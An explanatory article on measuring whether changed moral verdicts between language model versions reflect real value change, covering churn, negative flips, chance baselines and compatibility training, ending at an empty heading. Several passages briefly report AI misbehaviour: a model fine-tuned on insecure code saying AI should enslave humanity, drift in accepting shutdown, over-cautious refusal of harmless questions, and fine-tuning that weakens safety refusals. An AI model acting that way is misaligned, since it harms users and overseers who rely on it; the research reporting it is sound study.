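# Do changed moral verdicts between AI model versions show a change in values?

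## What counts as a flipped verdict, and how often verdicts flip by chance

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many moral questions. Some users ask whether they were in the wrong in a family quarrel, and researchers give the models long lists of moral cases to find out which values the answers express. Developers often replace these models with new versions, which answer some cases differently. For example, the answer about a particular action may change from "wrong" to "not wrong".

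A changed verdict between model versions sometimes reflects a change in values, but verdicts also change by chance. A model asked the same question twice may give two different answers, and a developer who trains a model twice on the same data gets two models that differ on some cases. Any count of changed verdicts between versions includes these chance differences.

A model version is a state of a model that its developers released or saved. Engineers call a version saved during training a checkpoint. A verdict is the model's answer to a moral case when the possible answers form a fixed set, such as "wrong" and "not wrong". A paragraph of advice counts as a verdict only after a person or another program has sorted it into such a set. A flip is a case on which two versions, or two runs of one version, give different verdicts.

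### Counting flips

Engineers were counting flips before chatbots were common. In 2016 Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate*, described what happens when a team retrains a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, again and again with new data. Alongside the real improvements come extra wins and losses that cancel out, which they called unnecessary churn. Later work uses "churn" for all changed predictions, good ones included:

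churn = cases on which the two versions give different verdicts ÷ all cases

Churn can be measured without knowing which verdicts are correct. Calling a flip a loss requires a reference verdict, which is the answer researchers treat as correct, such as the majority verdict of a human panel (whose members also sometimes change their verdicts). In a negative flip, the old version matched the reference verdict and the new one does not. A positive flip is the reverse.

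Suppose researchers give both versions the same 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers. The old version matches the reference on 850. The new version no longer matches on 60 of those, but it matches on 80 cases that the old version missed.

| | New version matches | New version does not match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version matches | 790 | 60 (negative flips) | 850 |
| Old version does not match | 80 (positive flips) | 70 | 150 |
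| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

The new version matches the reference on 870 cases, a gain of 2 percentage points. That figure doesn't show that 140 verdicts changed, a churn of 14%. When there are more than two possible answers, churn can exceed the total of the two kinds of flip, because both versions can differ from the reference and from each other.

The negative flip rate has two definitions, and papers do not always make clear which one they use. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which looks for ways to train new image classifiers that keep the old ones' correct answers, divides by all cases, which gives 60/1,000, or 6.0%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the cases that the old version got right, which gives 60/850, or 7.1%. The two figures are close here only because the old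 version got most cases right. If it had matched the reference on 300 cases and the new version had lost the same 60, the rates would be 6% and 20%.

Sheng and Lu counted flips on factual questions, mathematics and programming, in pairs of chatbot versions where the newer one scored higher on average. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the open model Qwen2.5 answered "blue whale", the answer marked correct in the test, while its successor Qwen3 answered "howler monkey".

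Yan and colleagues also use a relative rate, which divides the negative flip rate by the old version's accuracy times the new version's error rate. That product is the negative flip rate we would expect if the two versions' errors were independent. In the example, the product is 0.85 × 0.13, or about 11%, and the actual rate of 6.0% is a little over half of that. So the two versions miss the same cases more often than chance would predict, but far from always.

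Accuracy sets only loose limits on churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a classifier with 90% accuracy and a successor with 91%. Churn is 1% if the successor keeps every correct answer and adds another 1%, and 19% if the two never err on the same case. The upper figure follows from a general bound in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), which is that churn cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. For the 1,000 moral cases the limits are 2% and 28%, so one has to measure churn to get the 14% figure.

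### Six reasons for a flip

The developers may have intended the change. For example, they may have decided that the model was too harsh on white lies and trained it to be milder. Training also has unintended side effects. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes a well-known case in which researchers trained a model only to write insecure code, and it then answered unrelated questions by saying that AI should enslave humanity.

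A flip can also come from the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the data and the starting weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts). Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers of the same design, trained on the same data from different starting weights. Both were right on 78.3% of the test images, and they disagreed on 10.4%.

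Sampling is the most familiar cause. A chatbot writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. For each piece, the model computes a probability for every possible token and draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw can stray from the most likely token. At temperature zero the program always takes the most likely token, so the answer is "at least theoretically" fixed, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) puts it.

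In practice, the same prompt can yield different tokens even at temperature zero, because of the machines and settings companies use to run a model. Computers round numbers, and the rounding errors depend on how the hardware groups its sums. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) measured six model families and found that the tokens can change with the number of other prompts the machine processes in the same batch. The rounding disturbance was exactly eight times as large in bfloat16 as in float16, both common 16-bit number formats. It is still small, and it can change a token only where two tokens are nearly tied. A changed token need not change the verdict, either. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of "the" turning into "that", which may leave the final answer the same.

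Other serving choices have larger effects. Kaplan found that readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between servers. Turning reasoning on or off can matter much more. A model Kaplan had trained on mostly harmful medical advice gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money would thus change many answers while the weights stay the same. Companies also update models without renaming them, so an outsider cannot always tell a serving change from a new version.

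The last cause is the question itself. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had four models assign the blame. They then altered the stories or the instructions and counted the verdicts that changed:

- Small edits that should not matter, such as a different time of day, flipped 7.5% of verdicts.
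- Retelling the same conflict from another point of view flipped 24.3%.
- Asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8%, and moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt flipped 22.5%.
- Dropping the fixed list of answers and leaving the model to reply freely flipped 55.0%.

The last figure is probably higher than the true rate of changed judgments, because another model sorted the free replies into five categories, and two people who sorted a sample of them agreed on only 66%.

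A model's bias toward the word "yes" or "no" can decide its verdict. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten recent models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. A model with a settled judgment should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored the word "no" and the option printed last so strongly that its bias reached 0.91 out of a possible 1, among the answers complete enough to score. A test that asked only one of the two questions would have recorded a firm moral position opposite to the one recorded by asking the other.

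Moral drift is a lasting change in how a model tends to judge moral cases, for better or worse, that survives re-asking, rewording and retraining with a new random seed. Flips from sampling and rounding errors tend to come and go when someone asks the question again, and flips from question format tend to do so when someone rewords it. Flips from the random seed persist through both, so only a new training run can reveal them. A change that meets all three conditions comes from the training that the developers chose, whether or not they intended the change. Kaplan's term, disposition drift, is similar but broader. It covers any change in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown, and does not require that the change survive a new seed.

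A verdict can also change while the order of a model's moral priorities stays nearly the same. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) found that models judged more leniently in Chinese but ranked their moral priorities in nearly the same order across languages (average rank correlation 0.88, where 1 means an identical order). Such a shift in leniency would flip the verdict on a case near the line between "wrong" and "not wrong".

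### The flips to expect from chance

How many flips should one expect if nothing has changed? A short derivation gives the answer. Take one case with two possible answers. The old version answers "wrong" with probability p and the new version with probability q, and each answer is an independent draw. The versions differ when the old one answers "wrong" and the new one does not, or the other way round, so the chance of a flip is

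p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

By the same reasoning, the old version asked twice differs from itself with probability 2p(1 − p), and the new version with probability 2q(1 − q). This is repeat disagreement: how often verdicts differ when nothing relevant has changed. The average of the two is p + q − p² − q². Excess disagreement is the churn between the versions minus that average:

(p + q − 2pq) − (p + q − p² − q²) = p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)²

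When a case has more than two possible answers, let pₖ and qₖ be the old and new versions' probabilities of giving answer k. The two versions disagree with probability 1 − Σpₖqₖ. The old version disagrees with itself with probability 1 − Σpₖ², and the new version with probability 1 − Σqₖ². Subtracting the average of these two self-disagreement rates from the rate of disagreement between versions leaves exactly ½Σ(pₖ − qₖ)². The figure for a whole test set is the average over its cases.

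| p (old) | q (new) | Flips | Average repeat disagreement | Excess disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 46% | 45% | 1 point |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 42% | 33% | 9 points |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 81 points |

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.7, nearly half the verdicts flip, and all but one percentage point of that would have happened without any update. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.05, the old version almost always condemned the act, the new one almost never does, and most of the flips are excess. Churn by itself can mislead, because in the middle rows, the one with 42% churn has nine times as much excess as the one with 46%.

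Excess disagreement squares the difference between the two versions' probabilities of answering "wrong", which makes small shifts look even smaller. If a new version became 10 percentage points more likely to answer "wrong" on every case in a test, the excess would be only 1 point. The measure also doesn't show the direction of a shift, so a version that grew harsher on half the cases and milder on the other half would score the same as one that grew harsher on all of them by the same amount. It therefore makes sense to report the average shift as well. Real tests also estimate these probabilities from a limited number of answers, so a measured excess can even fall below zero by chance.

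Setting the temperature to zero does not solve the problem. Sheng and Lu do this to get reproducible answers, which is reasonable for their purpose of predicting which answers an update will lose. Repeat disagreement then drops to about zero, so every flip counts as excess. But if the verdict is a single word and the probability of "wrong" slips from 0.51 to 0.49, the verdict flips every time at temperature zero. With ordinary sampling, the excess would be 0.04 percentage points, which better reflects how little has changed.

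Chance flips are most common in close cases. With two possible answers, two runs of the same model disagree at most 50% of the time, when both answers are equally likely. With five equally likely answers, they disagree 80% of the time. A test full of hard dilemmas will therefore show more flips than a test full of clear wrongs, even if the update changed nothing. The Reddit stories fit this pattern. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva edited them, verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped 54.0% of the time, but verdicts that the other party was at fault flipped only 8.9% of the time. Verdicts were also most likely to flip in cases where a model already varied from run to run.

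Rates of repeat disagreement vary widely between models. Huang sent identical prompts to three models twice, days to weeks apart. Verdicts agreed 98.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 97.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.6-Luna. GPT-5.6-Luna therefore flipped on 14.4% of repeats, slightly more than the 14% churn in the example of 1,000 cases, with no announced update in between. Its average position on the dilemmas moved by less than 0.001 on a scale from −1 to +1. Random sampling would produce such a stable average, but so could shifts in opposite directions on individual dilemmas.

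Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's figures must be converted to pairwise rates to fit the formula. They asked each model about each case three times, at a fairly low temperature, and the three verdicts were not all the same in 3.9% of cases for GPT-4.1 and 13.4% for DeepSeek V3. When three verdicts split two to one, two of the three possible pairs differ, so the pairwise rates are roughly 2.6% and 8.9%. The researchers found that small edits to a story flipped 7.5% of verdicts on average, which they considered largely within the range of chance. The unconverted figures average 8.3% over the four models, but the pairwise rate averages only about 5.5%, so the edits flipped somewhat more verdicts than chance would. The gap is widest for GPT-4.1, at 7.3% with edits and 2.6% by chance, and some of those flips were probably real responses to the wording. For DeepSeek V3, the edits flipped 8.2% of verdicts,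 no more than the 8.9% expected by chance.

### What counts as a repeat

The formula does not define a "repeat", and what the subtraction can detect depends on the definition. The easiest option is to ask the same weights again. Kaplan does this to check the measurement itself. Every version answered every question twice, and the difference should be zero. On questions about self-interest, the 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, which is the number expected by chance. Repeats of this kind can show whether these particular weights behave differently from the old ones, but not why.

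Finding out whether the training recipe is responsible requires training again with new seeds. The same algebra applies if p is now the probability that a fresh run of the old recipe, asked once, answers "wrong", and q is the same probability for the new recipe. Two runs of the old recipe with different seeds disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). An old-recipe run and a new-recipe run disagree more often than the average of the two within-recipe rates, by (p − q)².

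The two tests can give opposite results on the same pair of versions. Suppose that, for a particular case, half of all training runs produce a model that always answers "wrong", and the other half produce a model that never does. A company retrains with the same recipe and happens to get the other kind of model. Re-asking shows an excess of 100 points, and retraining shows none. Both results are correct, because users now get a different verdict even though the recipe didn't change.

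Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, use three invented gender bias scores to show why single models are hard to compare. One trained model scores 0.35, the same model after a corrective step scores 0.25, and a new model trained with the correction from the start scores 0.30. With only one model of each kind, nobody can tell whether the last two scores differ because of when the correction was applied or because of the random seeds used in training. So the researchers trained 25 copies of BERT, an older Google language model, with different seeds. The copies ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 on a real measure of gender bias.

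With a spread that wide, it matters whether the new version started from the old one's weights. If it did, both versions carry the effects of the old random seed, and a comparison with models trained from scratch would add variation that didn't come from the update. Sellam and colleagues continued training each copy on text with the gendered pronouns swapped, then compared it with the same copy before the extra training. Bias fell by 0.162 on average, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). They also trained 25 models from scratch on the swapped text. These models had no earlier versions to compare with. Their bias was a further 0.064 lower than that of the continued models, but this difference could have been chance (p = 0.132).

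Even in the paired comparison, some of the fall may come from the extra training itself, because the continued copies received 50,000 more training steps than their starting points. When a new version is made by training an old one further, the matching comparison is therefore with a copy of the old version trained for just as long on unchanged data, with another seed.

Kaplan's experiments come near to this. To see what harmful medical advice does to a model, Kaplan compared it with the same model trained for just as long on correct answers to the same questions, and repeated some of the runs with a second seed. The original model refused 87% of harmful requests, the one trained on correct advice 79%, and the one trained on harmful advice 62%. Set against the original, the harmful advice seems to have cost 25 points. Set against the matching model, it cost 16. (With only 35 questions, the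 8-point gap between the original and the correctly trained model could itself be noise.)

All of this requires access to the weights or the training process. Someone who can only send questions to a closed model can establish that its behaviour changed by repeating and rewording them. Only the developer can test whether training with another random seed would have produced the same change.

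## Training a new model not to lose the old model's correct answers

A developer who controls the training can also try to prevent negative flips, using methods from image classification. Yan and colleagues give the example of photo software that makes fewer mistakes after an update but mislabels some pictures it used to get right. Each new mistake feels like a step backward to the owner of the photos. New errors can also break any other programs that rely on the classifier's output, even when the total number of errors has fallen.

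Negative flips arise because many different sets of weights reach about the same accuracy while making errors on different images. Ordinary training only minimizes average error, so it does not specifically preserve the old model's correct answers. Yan and colleagues estimated a negative flip rate of 5.2% between two classifiers that differed only in their starting weights, assuming that half the disagreements went each way. Even when the far more accurate ResNet-152 replaced AlexNet, an early design, about 3% of all images went from correctly to incorrectly classified. Copying the old model would prevent negative flips but also any improvement.

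### The loss function

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a number called the loss. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy: −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, averaged over the training examples. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 on that example, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. Yan and colleagues add a second term:

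loss = −log(probability of the correct label) + w × (distance between the new and old models' outputs)

The weight w is α + β if the old model got the example right and α if it did not. Yan and colleagues define the distance as half the squared difference between the two models' raw scores for the labels, before the scores become probabilities. Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation. Yan and colleagues call their version focal distillation because β concentrates the imitation on the examples the old model got right.

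They tried it first on a small classifier, trained twice on the same set of images, sorted into 1,000 categories. The old model's error rate was 30.24%. The positive flips in the table can be calculated from the error rates and the negative flips.

| Training of the new model | Error rate | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| α = 0, β = 1 (imitate only the old successes) | 31.52% | 5.25% | 3.97% |
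| α = 1, β = 0 (imitate everything equally) | 31.12% | 3.90% | 3.02% |
| α = 1, β = 5 | 30.47% | 2.35% | 2.12% |
| α = 1, β = 20 | 33.55% | 6.94% | 3.63% |

The best setting cut negative flips by almost two thirds and lowered accuracy by 0.18 points, but it also cut positive flips by two thirds. Yan and colleagues wanted the new model to imitate the old one only where the old one was right, but that version (α = 0) barely worked. In the version that worked, the new model also imitates the old model's mistakes, with less weight.

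The lost positive flips hardly matter in this test, because both models had the same design and data, so the new one had no advantage over the old one. They matter more when it does, as in another test where the new model had a larger design and about twice the training data. There, focal distillation lowered negative flips from 3.6% to 2.4% but also lowered positive flips from 15.1% to 10.2%, so the new model lost more than four corrections for every new error it avoided.

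Yan and colleagues also tried ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained models. They replaced one ensemble of 16 small classifiers with another and got 1.70% negative flips, fewer than with any setting of focal distillation, even though the new ensemble was trained without using the old one. Error also fell, to about 26%. Averaging cancels much of the chance variation between training runs. When the new ensemble used a larger design than the old one, negative flips were 1.64%, compared with 4.89% for single models, which suggests that most of the single models' negative flips in that upgrade were also due to chance. But running 16 models takes about 16 times as much computation as running one.

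### From images to language models

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) extended work on this problem to language models in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* They first required the new model to have the lowest loss possible without any negative flips. Because training can rarely meet that requirement, they relaxed it to a limit on negative flips, and then to a penalty. The penalty is a distillation term that applies only to examples where the new model is currently making a negative flip.

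They tested this on seven language tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. When they retrained BERT with only the random seed changed, negative flips averaged 4.3%. Distillation reduced that to 3.0% and an ensemble of five models to 1.9%. When they moved to a larger BERT, the average was 4.6%, and distillation reduced it more (to 2.9%) than the ensemble did (to 3.6%). That makes sense if ensembles mainly remove chance differences, while distillation also reduces real differences between models. But distillation didn't help on every task. In the seed-only retraining, it increased negative flips on one large task from 3.6% to 4.3%.

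For tasks with more complex outputs, *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found that up to three in ten of a new model's errors were on cases the old model had got right.

A cheaper method blends the two models' weights after training. In Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, the formula is

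blended weights = s × old weights + (1 − s) × new weights

where s is the old model's share. The new model has to start from the old one's weights, because a blend of two models that trained separately tends to be much worse than either. On a classifier of banking questions, a model retrained without regard to the old one had 3.0% negative flips. Starting from the old weights reduced this to 1.6%, and blending to 0.8%, with accuracy at 85.5% instead of 86.2%. Developers can choose s after training and raise it if users complain. The method did no better than ordinary retraining when the update added a new category to a news classifier. Ordinary retraining gave 3.5% negative flips, starting from the old weights raised that to 4.2%, and blending only brought it back to 3.6%. A moral classifier that gained a new verdict such as "it depends" might run into the same difficulty.

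*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) addresses a common situation: a company adapts a general language model to its own task by training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and must retrain the adapter when the general model changes. *MUSCLE* adds a further round of training. At each token of the training text, the loss pulls the adapter toward the new model if the adapter predicts the right token, and toward the old model if it predicts a wrong one.

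In their best-known result, the method cut negative flips by 40%, from 10.3% to 6.1% of cases, when Llama 2 replaced Llama 1. The test was to choose the most plausible continuation of a text. Accuracy also rose, from 72.9% to 79.5%, which by itself reduces negative flips. Yan and colleagues' relative rate, which adjusts for accuracy, fell from 52% to 41%, so about half of the cut came from better accuracy and the rest from closer agreement with the old model. On the same test, the method slightly increased negative flips when Phi 2 replaced Phi 1.5 (both small Microsoft models).

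Training pulls the new model toward the old one even where both are wrong. On another test, Echterhoff and colleagues compared this method with one that follows the old model only where it was right. Their method cut negative flips by 34%, while the more selective one cut them by 20%.

### How common the losses still are

Ordinary updates still lose many correct answers. Sheng and Lu studied five updates of small open models, and each update raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved 43 to 125, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those.

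Grading search results is closer to moral judgment, since the model applies loosely worded criteria and picks from a fixed list of answers. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive models grade how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3, and took human grades as the reference. The prompt stayed the same throughout. These are the negative flips with the simpler of their two prompts:

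| Update | Negative flips |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 28.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0 | 22.6% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 2.3% |

Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct grades, but that can't be right given their accuracy figures. GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade on about 58% of pairs and GPT-5 Mini on about 37%, so the newer model must have lost correct grades on at least 21% of all pairs, and 28% of 58% is only about 16%. The figures are consistent if the 28.0% and the corresponding number for Qwen 3.0 are shares of all pairs. In that case, GPT-5 Mini lost nearly half of its predecessor's correct grades, and Qwen 3.0 lost almost four in ten.

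The small Gemini figure may be mostly due to chance. Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash model three times and found that overall accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points, but many individual answers can change between runs even when the average stays steady, as happened with GPT-5.6-Luna on moral dilemmas.

### Carrying the method over to moral verdicts

The nearest published work is *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which studies training on human preferences, a method developers use to make chatbots helpful and harmless. It reports that this training makes some answers worse, for instance when a model becomes so cautious that it declines harmless questions. *FlipGuard* adds a penalty that applies only when the model in training does worse on an example than it did before. On Chinese questions about responsibility and safety, GPT-4 Turbo judged the new answer worse than the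 old one in 53.6% of cases without the penalty and 28.0% with it. With the same training method on English data about helpfulness and harmlessness, the penalty reduced how often the new answer lost to the old one from 32.2% to 28.3%, but also reduced how often it won from 50.0% to 44.1%.

These scores compare whole answers, so a politer answer can score higher even if its moral verdict hasn't changed. *CounterMoral* (2026) tests how well researchers can change a model's moral judgments under four ethical frameworks, not how well they can preserve them. No published study seems to have trained a model against negative flips in fixed moral verdicts, so applying the method to them extends the published work.

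Take an invented case. A man with dementia keeps asking for his wife, who died years ago, and his daughter tells him that she is out shopping. The old version answers that the lie was "wrong" with probability 0.9. Let α be 1 and β be 5, as in the best image test, and measure distance with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, which Xie and colleagues use. The loss on this case is then lowest when the new version's probability of "wrong" is

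q = (t + 0.9w) ÷ (1 + w)

where t is 1 if the reference verdict is "wrong" and 0 if it is "not wrong". The result is a weighted average of the reference verdict and the old version's probability. (A real model uses the same weights for every case, so it would only come near this value.)

| Reference | Its verdict | w | New probability of "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel, 7 of 10 for "not wrong" | not wrong | 1 | 45% |
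| The old version's own verdict | wrong | 6 | 91% |
| Written principle, if it permits the lie | not wrong | 1 | 45% |
| Written principle, if it forbids the lie | wrong | 6 | 91% |

With the panel as reference, the verdict changes narrowly. Cross-entropy alone would push the probability of "wrong" toward zero, but the old version's mistake keeps it at 45%. If the developers trained on the panel's actual split (t = 0.3) instead of its majority, the probability would be 60% and the old verdict would remain. Panels also make mistakes, and the extra weight would preserve any that the old version shared.

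If the old version's verdict is the reference, the old version is right by definition, so every change is a negative flip and the negative flip rate equals churn. The loss protects old mistakes as strongly as sound verdicts. It may also protect verdicts that depend on an accident of wording. In one of their Reddit stories, van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced the narrator's closing question about being at fault with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator. A developer who had recorded only one wording would preserve whichever verdict that wording produced.

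Someone has to apply a written principle to the case to get a reference verdict. Suppose the principle is "Do not deceive people in ways that harm them." One reader may find no harm in sparing the father fresh grief, while another may think the lie denies him the truth about his own life. Whether the figure is 45% or 91% then depends on who applies the principle. Still, a principle can cover cases that no panel has seen, and if the developers revise it, they can work out which reference verdicts should change and explain why.

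### Is stability worth training for?

Echterhoff and colleagues argue that users form expectations about what a model gets right and even learn to work around its mistakes, so replacing one wrong answer with another also causes them problems. Changed moral verdicts create a further problem. Suppose a moderator removes posts partly on a model's advice, and the next version would have left them up. The people whose posts were removed are owed an explanation, and "the company retrained the model" is a poor one, whether the verdict changed because of a new policy or a new random seed. If the seed caused the change, preventing it loses no moral insight, because no new argument or evidence lay behind it.

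However, the added term does not distinguish such flips from warranted revisions. If the reference verdicts are out of date, it penalizes the revision outright. Even if they are up to date, α pulls the new version toward the old mistake, as in the dementia case. This can prevent many corrections when the new model is better, as in the image test, which gave up four corrections for each loss avoided. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that their method may also pass on the old model's biases, but they did not test this.

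A stable verdict may also be a bad one. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained models on moral argument and measured consistency and validity separately. It tested consistency by checking whether a verdict stayed the same when the answer options changed places. Its validity tests included whether the model avoided simply siding with the person telling the story. The training made models "decisive but pliable", in the words of the paper's subtitle.

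Compatibility training also makes the negative flip rate weaker evidence that a model's values have stayed the same. Suppose a developer trains a new version to keep its verdicts on thousands of short cases and then reports few negative flips on similar cases. The model may still have become more lenient in long conversations, or on subjects the cases don't cover. The low count would show that the training worked on cases of that kind, but it would be little evidence of how the model judges others.

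The case for training for compatibility is therefore strongest where a human panel largely agrees and the old version agrees with it, and weakest where the old verdict is the only standard for judging the new one. A developer who trains for compatibility should also count flips in a version trained without it, because comparing the two shows which changes the method suppressed. With weight blending, this comparison needs no extra training because the unblended new model already exists.

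## Training the same model twice on the same data

Some of the flips that compatibility training prevents would have happened even if the developers had retrained the model without changing anything. The clearest evidence comes from studies that train a model several times on identical data and measure how often the resulting models disagree on the same cases.

### Ten runs of one image classifier

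For *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, researchers at Google trained the same classifier ten times on each of several public image collections. The runs differed in their starting weights, the order of the images and the random alterations made to the images during training.

| Image collection | Accuracy | Churn between two runs | Churn on images the first run got right |
|---|---|---|---|
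| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 94.0% | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 73.3% | 26.8% | 11.4% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 76.0% | 15.2% | 5.9% |

Accuracy varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 points from run to run. The last column gives the negative flip rate, which is the share of images labeled correctly in the first run that were labeled incorrectly in the second. On ImageNet, these flips make up about 4.5% of all images. About as many images went from incorrect to correct, and about 6% got two different incorrect labels. A moral test that allows only "wrong" and "not wrong" can't produce that last kind of flip, so the ImageNet churn probably overestimates the churn on such a test.

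The researchers also removed one source of chance at a time, using a smaller classifier on CIFAR-10. With nothing fixed, churn was 8.0%. Giving every run the same starting weights lowered it to 5.7%, while fixing only the order of the images lowered it to 7.9%. With both fixed, churn fell to zero on ordinary processors but was still 3.7% on graphics processors, which are used to train most large models. Small variations in the hardware's calculations made the weights diverge within 100 training steps. A developer who reuses the old random seed may therefore still get a different model.

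Some of these flips come from near-ties, where a tiny shift in probability changes the top answer. A run's lead is the gap in probability between its top answer and the runner-up. The paper proves that two runs can disagree on the top answer only if the total difference between their probabilities is larger than the smaller of their two leads. But near-ties do not explain all the churn, because the full sets of probabilities also differed substantially between runs.

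### Why equally good models conflict

Churn first worried engineers partly because it makes improvements hard to prove. Cormier and colleagues counted each changed prediction as a win or a loss for the new model, with equal odds if neither model is better. A new model with 10 changed predictions then needs 9 wins to show a significant improvement, and one with 1,000 needs 527. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. If churn is 1%, people need to check only about 10 changed cases to confirm the gain, but if churn is 19%, they need to check almost 1,000. In the earlier example of 1,000 moral cases, the new version had 80 wins and 60 losses. It needed 81 wins out of 140 to reach the usual 5% threshold, so its better agreement with the panel could be luck.

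*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* examines models that perform about equally well on the same task, which statisticians call the Rashomon set. The researchers trained small networks on census, credit and mortgage data, repeated the training with different seeds, and marked every test case on which any two runs disagreed. They then simulated updates by comparing a model trained on all the data with one trained on 95% of it (a small update) or half of it (a large one).

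With standard networks, the marked cases made up 2% to 5% of each test set but contained 73% to 85% of the flips from the small update. Most people whose result changed in that update had already received different results from different training runs of the old recipe. For the large update, the share was 47% to 68%. New data probably caused more of the remaining flips, though more training runs would also have revealed more unstable cases.

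*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier findings that these conflicts are most pronounced near the decision boundary, where a classifier switches from one answer to the other, and that they disproportionately affect people from minority groups.

### Steady scores and unsteady answers in language models

Developers train a language model in at least two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of examples how to do a task or behave as an assistant. Each stage has its own random seed.

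Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues pretrained BERT ten times at each of five sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times (*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, 2021). Two mid-sized models with different fine-tuning seeds gave different answers on about 8% of cases in a test of whether one sentence follows from another, although their accuracies differed by 0.1 points.

Overall accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many individual answers flip. On a test of 10,000 cases, 8% churn means 800 flips. If each flip is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the net change is typically about √800, or 28 cases, which is 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. A longer test makes the overall score steadier but doesn't reduce the share of answers that flip.

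In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) measured both kinds of variation on 13 language tasks. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 relative of BERT, with five seeds per task. The flip rates below are 100% minus their consistency score, the share of cases on which two runs agree.

| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds | Flips between two seeds |
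|---|---|---|---|
| Do two questions mean the same? | 92.0% | 0.07 points | 4.0% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 85.1% | 0.24 points | 5.2% |
| Does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? | 68.4% | 2.8 points | 20.9% |
| Which of two events is the likelier cause or effect? | 73.2% | 12.8 points | 32.4% |

In the top two rows, accuracy barely changes between runs, so a developer who looked only at that score would have no reason to suspect that one answer in 20 or 25 had changed. In the bottom row, accuracy varies widely, which suggests that some runs learned the task much better than others.

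Overall scores can also move a lot in tests of safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models on ordinary questions and answers, then counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, one recipe for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the random seed. A researcher who used only one seed could easily have mistaken this variation for an effect of the training data. The two models responded differently to at least 40 requests, and probably more, since flips in opposite directions cancel out in the score. Some of the gap may come from random sampling of the answers.

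Real updates usually involve new data as well as a new seed. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) studied the effect of new data that are only another sample of the same kind. For nine chemistry datasets, they trained each network on a random draw from the training set, with repeats allowed, so each draw contained about 63% of the distinct molecules. Two such networks differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points on average, but they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of predictions.

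Averaging five networks trained on the same draw, with different starting weights, hardly reduced this churn on most of the datasets, but averaging five networks that each had their own draw reduced it by 40% to 54%. Moral training data often come from a limited group of human raters. If a company replaces last year's ratings with ratings from similar people, some verdicts will flip because of who happened to be in each group. A baseline that varies only the seed would leave out those flips and make the update look more meaningful than it was.

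### Would moral verdicts flip as much?

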